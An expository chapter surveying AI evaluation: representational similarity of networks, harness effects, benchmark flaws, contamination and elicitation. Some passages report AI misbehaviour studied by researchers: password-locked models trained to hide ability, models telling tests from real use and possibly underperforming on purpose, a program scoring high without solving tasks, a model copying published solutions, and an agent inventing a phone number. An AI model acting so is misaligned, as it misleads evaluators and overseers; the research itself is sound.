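Algebra shows that networks with the same outputs can differ internally, but not that ordinary training produces such differences. Mutlu (2026) tested whether it does in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, using pairs of small digit classifiers. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order, for up to 10,000 updates.

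Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. He compared the networks' internal representations using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a standard measure of similarity.

CKA starts by running the same inputs through both networks and recording the activity at a chosen layer. This gives one table per network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, call the tables X and Y. A formula equivalent to the one in Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, is

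CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, CKA asks whether inputs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. It runs from 0 to 1. Renumbering the neurons, rotating the whole representation or doubling all the activity leaves it unchanged, so it ignores some differences that do not matter.

CKA can differ from 1 even when two networks compute the same function. For the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), it is about 0.71 between the balanced and lopsided networks, which compute the same function. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that two networks would ever answer differently. Braun and colleagues applied a related similarity measure to networks whose weights drifted among equivalent solutions. When the representations were free to vary, the similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably while the outputs stayed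 fixed.

Mutlu's score is 1 minus the average CKA at two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement. The 16 matched pairs averaged 0.139. The difference remained after much longer shared training, with an average of 0.190 in five pairs that trained together for 50,000 updates. The difference may have arisen because the early phases used different digits, so Mutlu ran five more pairs in which both early phases used all ten digits, upright in one and turned 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162.

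It is unclear how large a difference 0.139 is. The experiments do not include pairs of networks trained with the same task order but different shuffles of the images, which would show how much networks differ because of shuffling alone. They also cover only one small network design and one easy dataset.

Despite the internal difference, neither network had lost information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks at 10,000 updates and trained new linear probes on one layer of each. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the probes on the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on average, well within the half-point margin he had set in advance. The probes had to be new because, as Braun and colleagues found, a linear decoder fitted to one representation soon stops working as the weights drift, even when the network's outputs never change.

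The matched pairs also disagreed on about 3% of individual images, which is a lot for networks that made so few mistakes. After 10,000 updates, networks with each history got about 1.5% of the test images wrong on average, and paired networks gave different answers on 2.7%. Two networks with that error rate could hardly disagree more often, so they must have been making mostly different mistakes. Marr's observation that algorithms can be told apart by how they fail applies here, but different mistakes alone do not establish that these networks used different algorithms.

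### Two drawings of a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are easier to inspect than a digit classifier, because every neuron can be displayed as a picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it at every position draws one complete image. Plotting a single neuron's activity at every position shows what that neuron contributes to the image.

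Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed a user 15 images, the user chose one or more as parents, and the software randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. Users had no fixed target, and one line of descent eventually produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the skull network's architecture, gave it new random weights and trained it in the conventional way, by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network drew effectively the same skull.

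The neurons looked very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons handled the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The conventionally trained network had irregular patterns that did not become symmetric until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of a face, with several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, neurons that change the hair colour in a picture also change the foliage behind it.

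Their main test was a *weight sweep*, in which they gradually changed one weight, left the rest alone and redrew the image. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the sweeps bent the image into meaningless shapes. The researchers printed a selection of sweeps meant to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published all the others in a database.

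Kumar and colleagues tested whether the network only seemed disordered because they were looking at single neurons, when the orderly structure lay along some combination of them. The algebra of Q makes this a reasonable concern. They plotted the main directions of variation in each layer and moved many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in sensible ways.

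The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Picbreeder produced new images by randomly changing a network's weights, and users kept the offspring they liked, so a network whose mutants mostly produced poor images would have left few descendants. The weight sweep therefore measures something close to what the breeding rewarded and conventional training did not. This fits the finding by Braun and colleagues that weight noise, unlike test performance, favours orderly representations. The difference in what was rewarded makes the contrast between the skulls less surprising, and it weakens the case that conventional training does something wrong when the goal is only to get the answers right.

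In a partial replication, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the human users with AI models that can interpret images. One run produced an image of a skull, and the team repeated the weight sweeps on it. Most changes were fairly smooth and left a recognisable skull, but no weight cleanly controlled a mouth or a wink.

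That is mild support. The new skull was a different, cruder image, and Earle and colleagues compared its sweeps with those of the conventionally trained network from 2025. The two networks therefore did not have matched outputs, which were what made the original experiment valuable. Evolution had also shaped both the connections and the weights of one network, while gradient descent had adjusted only the weights of the other, so the networks differed in two ways at once. Kumar is an author of both papers, so the replication isn't independent.

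### Two ways to add on a clock face

Interpreting pictures of neurons relies heavily on visual judgment. In arithmetic, researchers can write down the procedure they think a network uses and check it against the numbers the network computes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They used 59 hours instead of 12. Networks of two slightly different designs learned the task, and both arranged the numbers around circles.

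Earlier researchers had found networks that seemed to add the two angles, as a clock hand does. This requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A standard network can multiply through its *attention* mechanism, which controls how much each token's processing draws on the other tokens. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant in one of their designs so that it could not do this, and the network appeared to use the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face instead. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2, the centre and 8, so finding the line gives the sum. These lines cut the face into slices, which is why the method is called "pizza".

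The pizza procedure has a weak spot. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so it cannot tell those sums apart. The weakness shows in the scores that a network gives to each possible answer *c*:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

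The network compensated for the weak spot by using several circles with different spacings, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle were closer together on another. It answered 32.8% of the sums correctly with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer every sum correctly.

For two years this was a popular example of networks solving one problem by different methods. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two networks that the 2023 team had published. They grouped the neurons that responded at the same spacing and studied each group as a whole, rather than one neuron at a time. In both networks, the groups' activity formed the same flat disc, as the pizza, or midpoint, method predicts, and two dimensions captured more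 than 99% of its variation. Activity in both was also strongest when the two numbers were equal, a pattern that had been thought to identify the pizza method. They concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a more abstract analysis. It reports that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves one candidate.

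Zhong and colleagues still measured a difference between the two networks in how their confidence varied with the gap between the two numbers. Whether the networks use two procedures or one procedure that ends in two ways depends on the level of description, much as Marr's cash registers can share an algorithm but have different circuits.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to make the question precise. They count two descriptions of a procedure as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they make copies of each, changing parts that do not affect its answers, and check whether a copy's representation is closer to that of its own original or to that of the other network. The score is near 1 if closeness can't be used to identify which network a copy came from, and 0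 if each copy is always closer to its own original. This deals with much of the trouble that Q causes, because it compares the difference between two networks with the differences among networks that share a procedure.

One test of a similarity measure used 600 networks whose procedures were known. The networks had to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six procedures sorted the list first, and the other two counted duplicates. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy was almost no help in identifying which procedure a network used. Networks with the same procedure had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 across the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

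### Do networks converge?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues defended the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. Some researchers go further and expect representations to become more alike as models grow, a view often called the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, equal performance by large models would be better evidence that they work similarly inside than the results above suggest.

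There is some evidence of this in language models. Brown and colleagues used CKA to compare models in the Pythia family, which are openly available and have similar designs but different sizes. The early layers were very alike in models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and some larger pairs also had similar middle layers. But the middle layers of a 2.8-billion-parameter version were unlike those of any other tested model with at least a billion parameters. The benchmark results did not reveal this difference, since they improved steadily with size across the family. Brown and colleagues noticed that parts of the model's design also broke the family pattern.

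Sun and Toneva applied their own similarity measure to Pythia and to GPT-2, an OpenAI model family from 2019. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Average similarity was 0.73 within Pythia and 0.92 within GPT-2, but only 0.13 between the two families. On this task the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia matched the other Pythia models, including one with 160 million parameters. A model can therefore differ from the rest of its family in how it processes general text and still share a procedure with them on one narrow task.

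These results are better evidence that models within a family converge than that models in general do. Models in a family share a design and much of their training, which could make them alike regardless of size. The models studied are also all tiny by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about whether the strongest models from different developers are similar inside.

Two networks can also look different inside when they represent the same features. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by letting each neuron take part in several, an arrangement called *superposition*, though researchers disagree about how common this is. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) showed that superposition can make networks with the same features look different. Suppose one network gives a feature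 its own neuron, while another blends the feature equally with two others. If the features are independent, the best match between those neurons has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. With *n* features per neuron, the correlation falls to 1/√n.

Longon and colleagues tried to undo the blending with *sparse autoencoders*, small auxiliary networks that re-express activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They began with pairs of toy networks that squeezed 64 known features into 32 neurons. Matching the recovered features instead of the neurons brought the similarity score much closer to 1. It also raised the scores in deep layers of image classifiers trained twice from different random starting weights, but lowered them in a middle layer of one design, possibly because the autoencoder added errors of its own.

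Some of the differences researchers find between networks are therefore probably differences in arrangement. We can't tell whether this is true of Mutlu's digit classifiers, because Longon and colleagues did not test CKA. They tested measures that match neurons or predict one network's activity from another's. They also acknowledge that in real networks, where nobody knows the true features, the autoencoders may be building new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

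### When the difference reaches the outputs

The clearest case of a hidden difference that later mattered is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the answers.

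McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to detect shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that checks only for shared words will classify this as an implication. On swaps of this kind, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was unreliable. The standard test had not revealed this variation, because the copies' scores on it spanned only 1.2 points.

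Four years later, Brown and colleagues took the group of these sentences on which the copies' scores had varied most, and looked for internal differences between the ten copies that scored best on that group and the ten that scored worst. They used *stitching*, which runs the early layers of one network and feeds the result into the later layers of another. Through roughly the first three quarters of the layers, they could swap good and bad copies with almost no loss of accuracy. In later layers, swaps between a good copy and a bad one noticeably reduced accuracy, while swaps within either group still had almost no effect. CKA also separated the two groups in the late layers. Both methods revealed the difference using only the ordinary sentences, on which the copies' scores looked the same.

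This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find weaknesses before they cause failures, because building a good set of trick sentences takes a lot of work and requires knowing which trick to try. But Brown and colleagues already knew which copies were good. They did not show that someone without that knowledge could have sorted all 100 correctly or predicted what errors the odd late layers would cause.

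Further training can reveal differences between networks that give the same answers to every question. Suppose someone wants the input (1, 0) to produce some of the second output as well as the first. For a given error, one small step of gradient descent moves the lopsided network's output 100 times as far in the desired direction as the balanced network's. If instead (0, 1) should produce some of the first output, the step moves the lopsided network's output only a hundredth as far as the balanced network's. The lopsided network therefore initially learns the first change 10,000 times faster than the second, while the balanced network learns both equally fast. The two networks would differ under Chollet's definition of intelligence, even though they would get the same score on any test of their original task. This could also affect elicitation, because an evaluator who trains two equally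 good models a little further may get very different results from them.

Mutlu's digit classifiers show a much weaker effect of this kind. With only 50 labelled examples of each digit, new probes were 0.58 percentage points more accurate on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. With 25 examples the gap was about one point, but it could have been due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to hurt large models in a similar way, by making them worse at learning continually, at inventing things and at reasoning where training data are scarce. Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in three more trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. As they suggest, GPT-3 may have used different processes to add stationery and poultry, but six trials are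 too few to rule out an effect of the wording. They also say that such errors become rarer in larger models and that the fracture may persist. If so, ordinary questions will become less useful for detecting it as models improve, and researchers will need to test the hypothesis by changing weights, retraining models or examining their internal activity.

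## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

Comparing networks showed that equal scores can hide internal differences. An evaluator can also keep one model and change the test. In Jo and Wilson's sum, the capability term θᵢ is then the same before and after, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

φ′ᵢ − φᵢ = Δs + Δr + Δg + … + (ε′ᵢ − εᵢ)

Here Δs, Δr and Δg are the changes in the shifts from phrasing, settings and context. If the score changes, the cause is the test, the elicitation or chance, because the model hasn't changed. To rule out chance, the evaluator has to rerun the original test and see how much its score varies.

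### Reading probabilities instead of asking

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out what a language model knows: reading the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and asking it a question. For example, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", because the subject is "keys". An evaluator with access to the probabilities can check this directly. The evaluator can also show the model the words and ask what is most likely to come next. Answering well requires the same information, but the model also has to interpret the question and report the result.

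Hu and Levy tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks. In one task, they checked whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", and also asked it which sentence was better. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The answers to prompts also matched the probabilities less closely as the wording and the task moved further from plain next-word prediction, which suggests that the questions themselves were an obstacle.

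The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model has no competence separate from its performance. A person can correct a slip given more time, but in his view extra time does nothing for a model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy propose treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. They add that extra resources, such as worked examples in the prompt or written reasoning before the answer, can sometimes correct a model's errors.

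Their result means that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The method is of little use for evaluating a finished product, because users will ask it questions. It also requires access that developers can withdraw. OpenAI withdrew that access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted the paper.

### Why small models lose more

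Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demands unrelated to the ability being tested hurt weak models more than strong ones. Developmental psychologists have long suspected a similar effect in children. Infants look towards a named object at six to nine months, well before they can say its name, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know.

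Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on easier and harder versions of four tasks. One task used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the harder version, the model had to produce the answer. In the easier version, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The other three tasks were continuing patterns of digits, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

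Models generally scored higher on the easier versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This interaction between model size and test version was statistically significant for every task except the puzzles. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tasks at ten points during its training. Its abilities showed up earlier on the easier versions, so when an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test.

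Guessing alone could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. It produces a right answer *k* of the time, but when choosing between two options it is right k + (1 − k)/2 of the time. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which in this case works out as

gap = ln(1 + 1/k)

The gap is 1.79 for a model that knows 20% of the answers and 0.81 for one that knows 80%, so it shrinks with ability even though nothing was hidden. The grammar and last-word tasks are better evidence, because guessing is equally likely to succeed under both methods in the grammar task, and the last-word task compares the probability of the correct word. The effect was strong for last words but only just significant for grammar.

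### Harnesses and reruns

Systems that act through tools have more ways to fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The system changes the code, and the evaluator runs tests that the system has not seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the harness the largest influence on results within the evaluator's set-up, especially for weaker models.

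Other comparisons also found that the same model scored differently with different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results for the older GPT-4o, which range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness.

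An openly available model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, which lowered the scores.

Most of these comparisons don't show how much a score varies when the same test is rerun unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports both kinds of variation on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's average score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Rerunning another model with no changes moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks.

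Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns as the baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a single command-line tool. The table shows some of their results on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, with commas separating reruns.

| Model (problems solved out of 45) | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
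|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent scored 11 points higher than OpenCode after one run, but the two were level after the second. Across all seven models, a median of 13% of these problems changed outcome when the harness was switched, and the median was the same when the same harness was run again. On a larger set of 447 easier problems, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

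Some pairings of model and software did show real effects. On the hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, in both runs. On the larger set, OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8 to 9 points. That model's answers sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue. An evaluator who saw only that score would have blamed the model for a limit in the software.

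Epoch AI's figures of 11 and 15 points are probably too large to be chance, since Liu and Han cite ten repeated runs on the same benchmark whose scores differed by no more than 6 points. Epoch AI's figures and the newer results both fit the view that a bad match between a model and a harness can lower the score a lot, while most well-made harnesses now give a capable model about the same score. The choice of harness can still affect the price. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

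### Recovering an ability hidden on purpose

When better prompts and harnesses no longer help, an evaluator can train the model a little on examples of good answers, but this training may teach the model something new. Researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know to find out whether such training recovers existing abilities.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly strong model to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. They then tried to recover the strong model's ability without the password, and compared the resulting score with its score with the password. They used separate problems for hiding the ability, recovering it and measuring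 the result.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model far less to learn from than a whole program. One example is very unlikely to have taught a model to program, so in those cases the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had.

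When Greenblatt and colleagues hid a model's abilities in several subjects, training it on examples from one of them usually unlocked the others, even if each had a different password. But training on examples from a subject in which the model's ability had never been hidden did little to unlock the rest.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote the examples, the trained model scored higher than the weaker model but well below its own score with the password, however many examples it received. An evaluator who saw the score level off might conclude that the model had reached its limit. That would be a serious mistake with a model more capable than the people writing the examples.

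Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no examples of them. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers kept the 64 best attempts for further training, then repeated the cycle. This recovered most of the hidden ability at programming, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the visible behaviour came from a very weak model, because there were too few correct attempts to build on. A model that is right 10% of the time produces about 64 correct answers in 640 attempts, while one that is right once in a thousand times has a better than even chance of producing none.

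Hiding an ability behind a password is artificial, and the model may have been easy to unlock because it had only recently learned to do this. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this possibility with tiny models that had hidden an ability this way from the start of their training. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number. The larger experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems, which may need a different number of examples. A model might also underperform deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities.

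### Remembered answers and faulty tests

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a benchmark whose scores could be too high as well as too low. OpenAI engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem did not include, so they rejected working programs. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

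OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This is *contamination*, meaning that the test material had been in their training data. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, which AI developers widely use for training.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, a good programmer who has never seen the original fix will fail, while a model that remembers the fix will pass. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible.

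The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which leaves at most 418 sound ones out of 500. In Liu and Han's results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 458 in Claude Code with no internet access, so it must have solved at least about 40 of the flawed problems. It is unclear from the score whether the model remembered the fixes, whether it guessed what the tests required, or whether some of the flaws were less serious than the reviewers thought. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed".

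OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar flaws. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 problems. The main defect could make correct solutions fail in 403 of these, and in 56 it gave away part of the answer or let incomplete solutions pass. When they rewrote an instruction to fix a confirmed flaw, they gave the new version to an engineer who had seen neither the original problem nor its solution, and kept it only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a competent person can solve the problem from the text alone, so a model's failure on it is more informative about the model's capability.

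The researchers' most useful experiment for detecting inflated scores was to block a model's access to published solutions. One leading model had solved 351 problems by copying these solutions from the internet. When it was run again with the site blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model could therefore solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the copying had hidden both that ability and its failures on the other third.

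### Correct definitions and failed applications

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen and still lack the ability people infer from its answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by noting that exams ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject. This works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

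Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation *f* of a concept as a way of classifying every possible example as valid or invalid, and they call the correct one *f*\*. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of S must be *f*\*. If a model can have interpretations that no human has, it may agree with *f*\* on S and still differ elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

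"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one when completing a poem, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. For concepts that the models had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples was 55%, but on a scale where random guessing, which is wrong half the time, counts as 100%. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

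Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that definitions are not valid keystones for models. They gave examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the same tasks to a group of people. Some classification tasks required judging psychological biases in internet forum posts, and many people who can define a bias would probably make mistakes on these too. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

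Another interpretation of the results is that the definition reflects what the model knows, while applying the concept makes additional demands. Writing a rhyme, for example, requires information about sounds, which a model that receives text as tokens may lack. The failed applications would then understate the model's grasp of the concept, which is the problem Millière and Rathkopf warn about when they discuss auxiliary demands. Still, anyone who wants poems from the model needs it to apply the concept.

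Another experiment tested the models' consistency by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later classify its own output. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, and GPT-4o was the worst at 0.64. In a separate procedure, models graded their own answers to questions they had written, which gave an average of 0.62 on a similar scale. The two measures rank the models very differently, so they are unlikely to reflect a single underlying lack of understanding. Gemini 2.0, for example, was among the most consistent on the first, at 0.09, and the worst on the second, at 0.86.

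### What success and failure establish

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score 100% on six benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving a single task (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). A system can therefore score high on these benchmarks with none of the ability they are meant to measure, if no one checks how it got the score. The result doesn't show that any commercial model earned its scores this way.

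People often say that a test gives a lower bound on capability, since whatever a system did, it must have been able to do. Write C for the highest score the system could genuinely achieve under suitable conditions, S for the score it got and F for the part of that score that was not genuine. Leaving chance aside,

C ≥ S − F

For the Berkeley program, S and F were equal, so the bound is zero. For the model that copied solutions to 351 problems, the lower bound on that set is 237. What counts as genuine depends on the claim. Remembered answers may be good enough for a help desk, but they are no evidence that a system can repair unfamiliar software.

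Chance can also raise the bound. An evaluator who tries ten harnesses and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. Rerunning the best harness, preferably on new problems, gives a less biased score.

A failure gives no upper bound by itself, because better elicitation might have added some amount U:

C = S − F + U

The test measures S, and a careful investigation can estimate F, but the result does not reveal U. An evaluator who claims that a system cannot do something needs a separate argument that U is small. Trying many prompts and harnesses helps, and training on good examples helps more, especially if the same procedure has recovered hidden abilities from similar models. The argument is weakest where the examples are poor or where the model succeeds so rarely that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Researchers can sometimes find knowledge inside a model that the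 model does not state, and such a finding would also be a reason to doubt that U is small.

How much the choice of harness matters depends on the decision. A company choosing software for its own staff can use the score from the harness it will run, and can ignore how well the model might do with a better one. A regulator asking whether anyone could use a model to cause harm needs an upper bound on what the model can do with any harness.

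### Tests in the open world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks have become a poor way to find the most that AI systems can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, because an evaluator running hundreds of tasks cannot spend thousands of dollars on each or step in whenever a website blocks the system. Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with a small number of long, realistic tasks, so that people can read the records closely and help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

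The first test required a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The test was mainly about the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The system built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

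The records revealed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form required a phone number, the system made one up. The evaluators had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

The main objection to this kind of evaluation, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, is that human help makes it unclear what is being measured. People stepped in five times during the run. Four of the interventions dealt with Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software, and the researchers say not blaming the system for the crash was a judgement call. The fifth came when the system could not find login details it had received earlier. They describe this as a lapse in memory management rather than a gap in capability, because the system recovered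 once prompted.

That distinction is hard to accept for a task lasting ten days, because keeping track of earlier information is part of what makes a long task difficult, and memory is one of the enablers an evaluator might want to learn about. The run shows that the system could publish an app with one reminder, but not that it could have done so alone. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and releasing the full records. Readers can then choose which claim to assess, but they cannot learn from the records what would have happened without the help.

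A single success also doesn't establish how often the system would succeed. A system with a true success rate of only 5% would still succeed on its only attempt one time in twenty. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for ranking systems and present it as an early warning. One genuine success can be enough for that purpose, because App Store operators have reason to prepare for automated submissions even if most attempts would fail.

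## Inferring abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers

A benchmark of 500 questions produces 500 results for each model, and most reports reduce them to one percentage. Statisticians can learn more by looking at which questions each model got right. They use the pattern to estimate a *latent ability*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that would account for the answers. They can do this without changing the test or looking inside the model.

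*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses *construct* to mean the hidden property that people take a score to reflect, such as reasoning or coding ability.

### Three theories of a score

Jo and Wilson compare several theories that researchers developed for testing people. The oldest, *classical test theory*, dates from the early twentieth century and writes a score as

φ = θ + ε

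where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε the error. The theory assumes that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with θ. If so, a candidate's average over many equivalent tests will settle on the true score. In practice the evaluator counts the right answers and gives every question the same weight, as nearly all AI benchmarks do.

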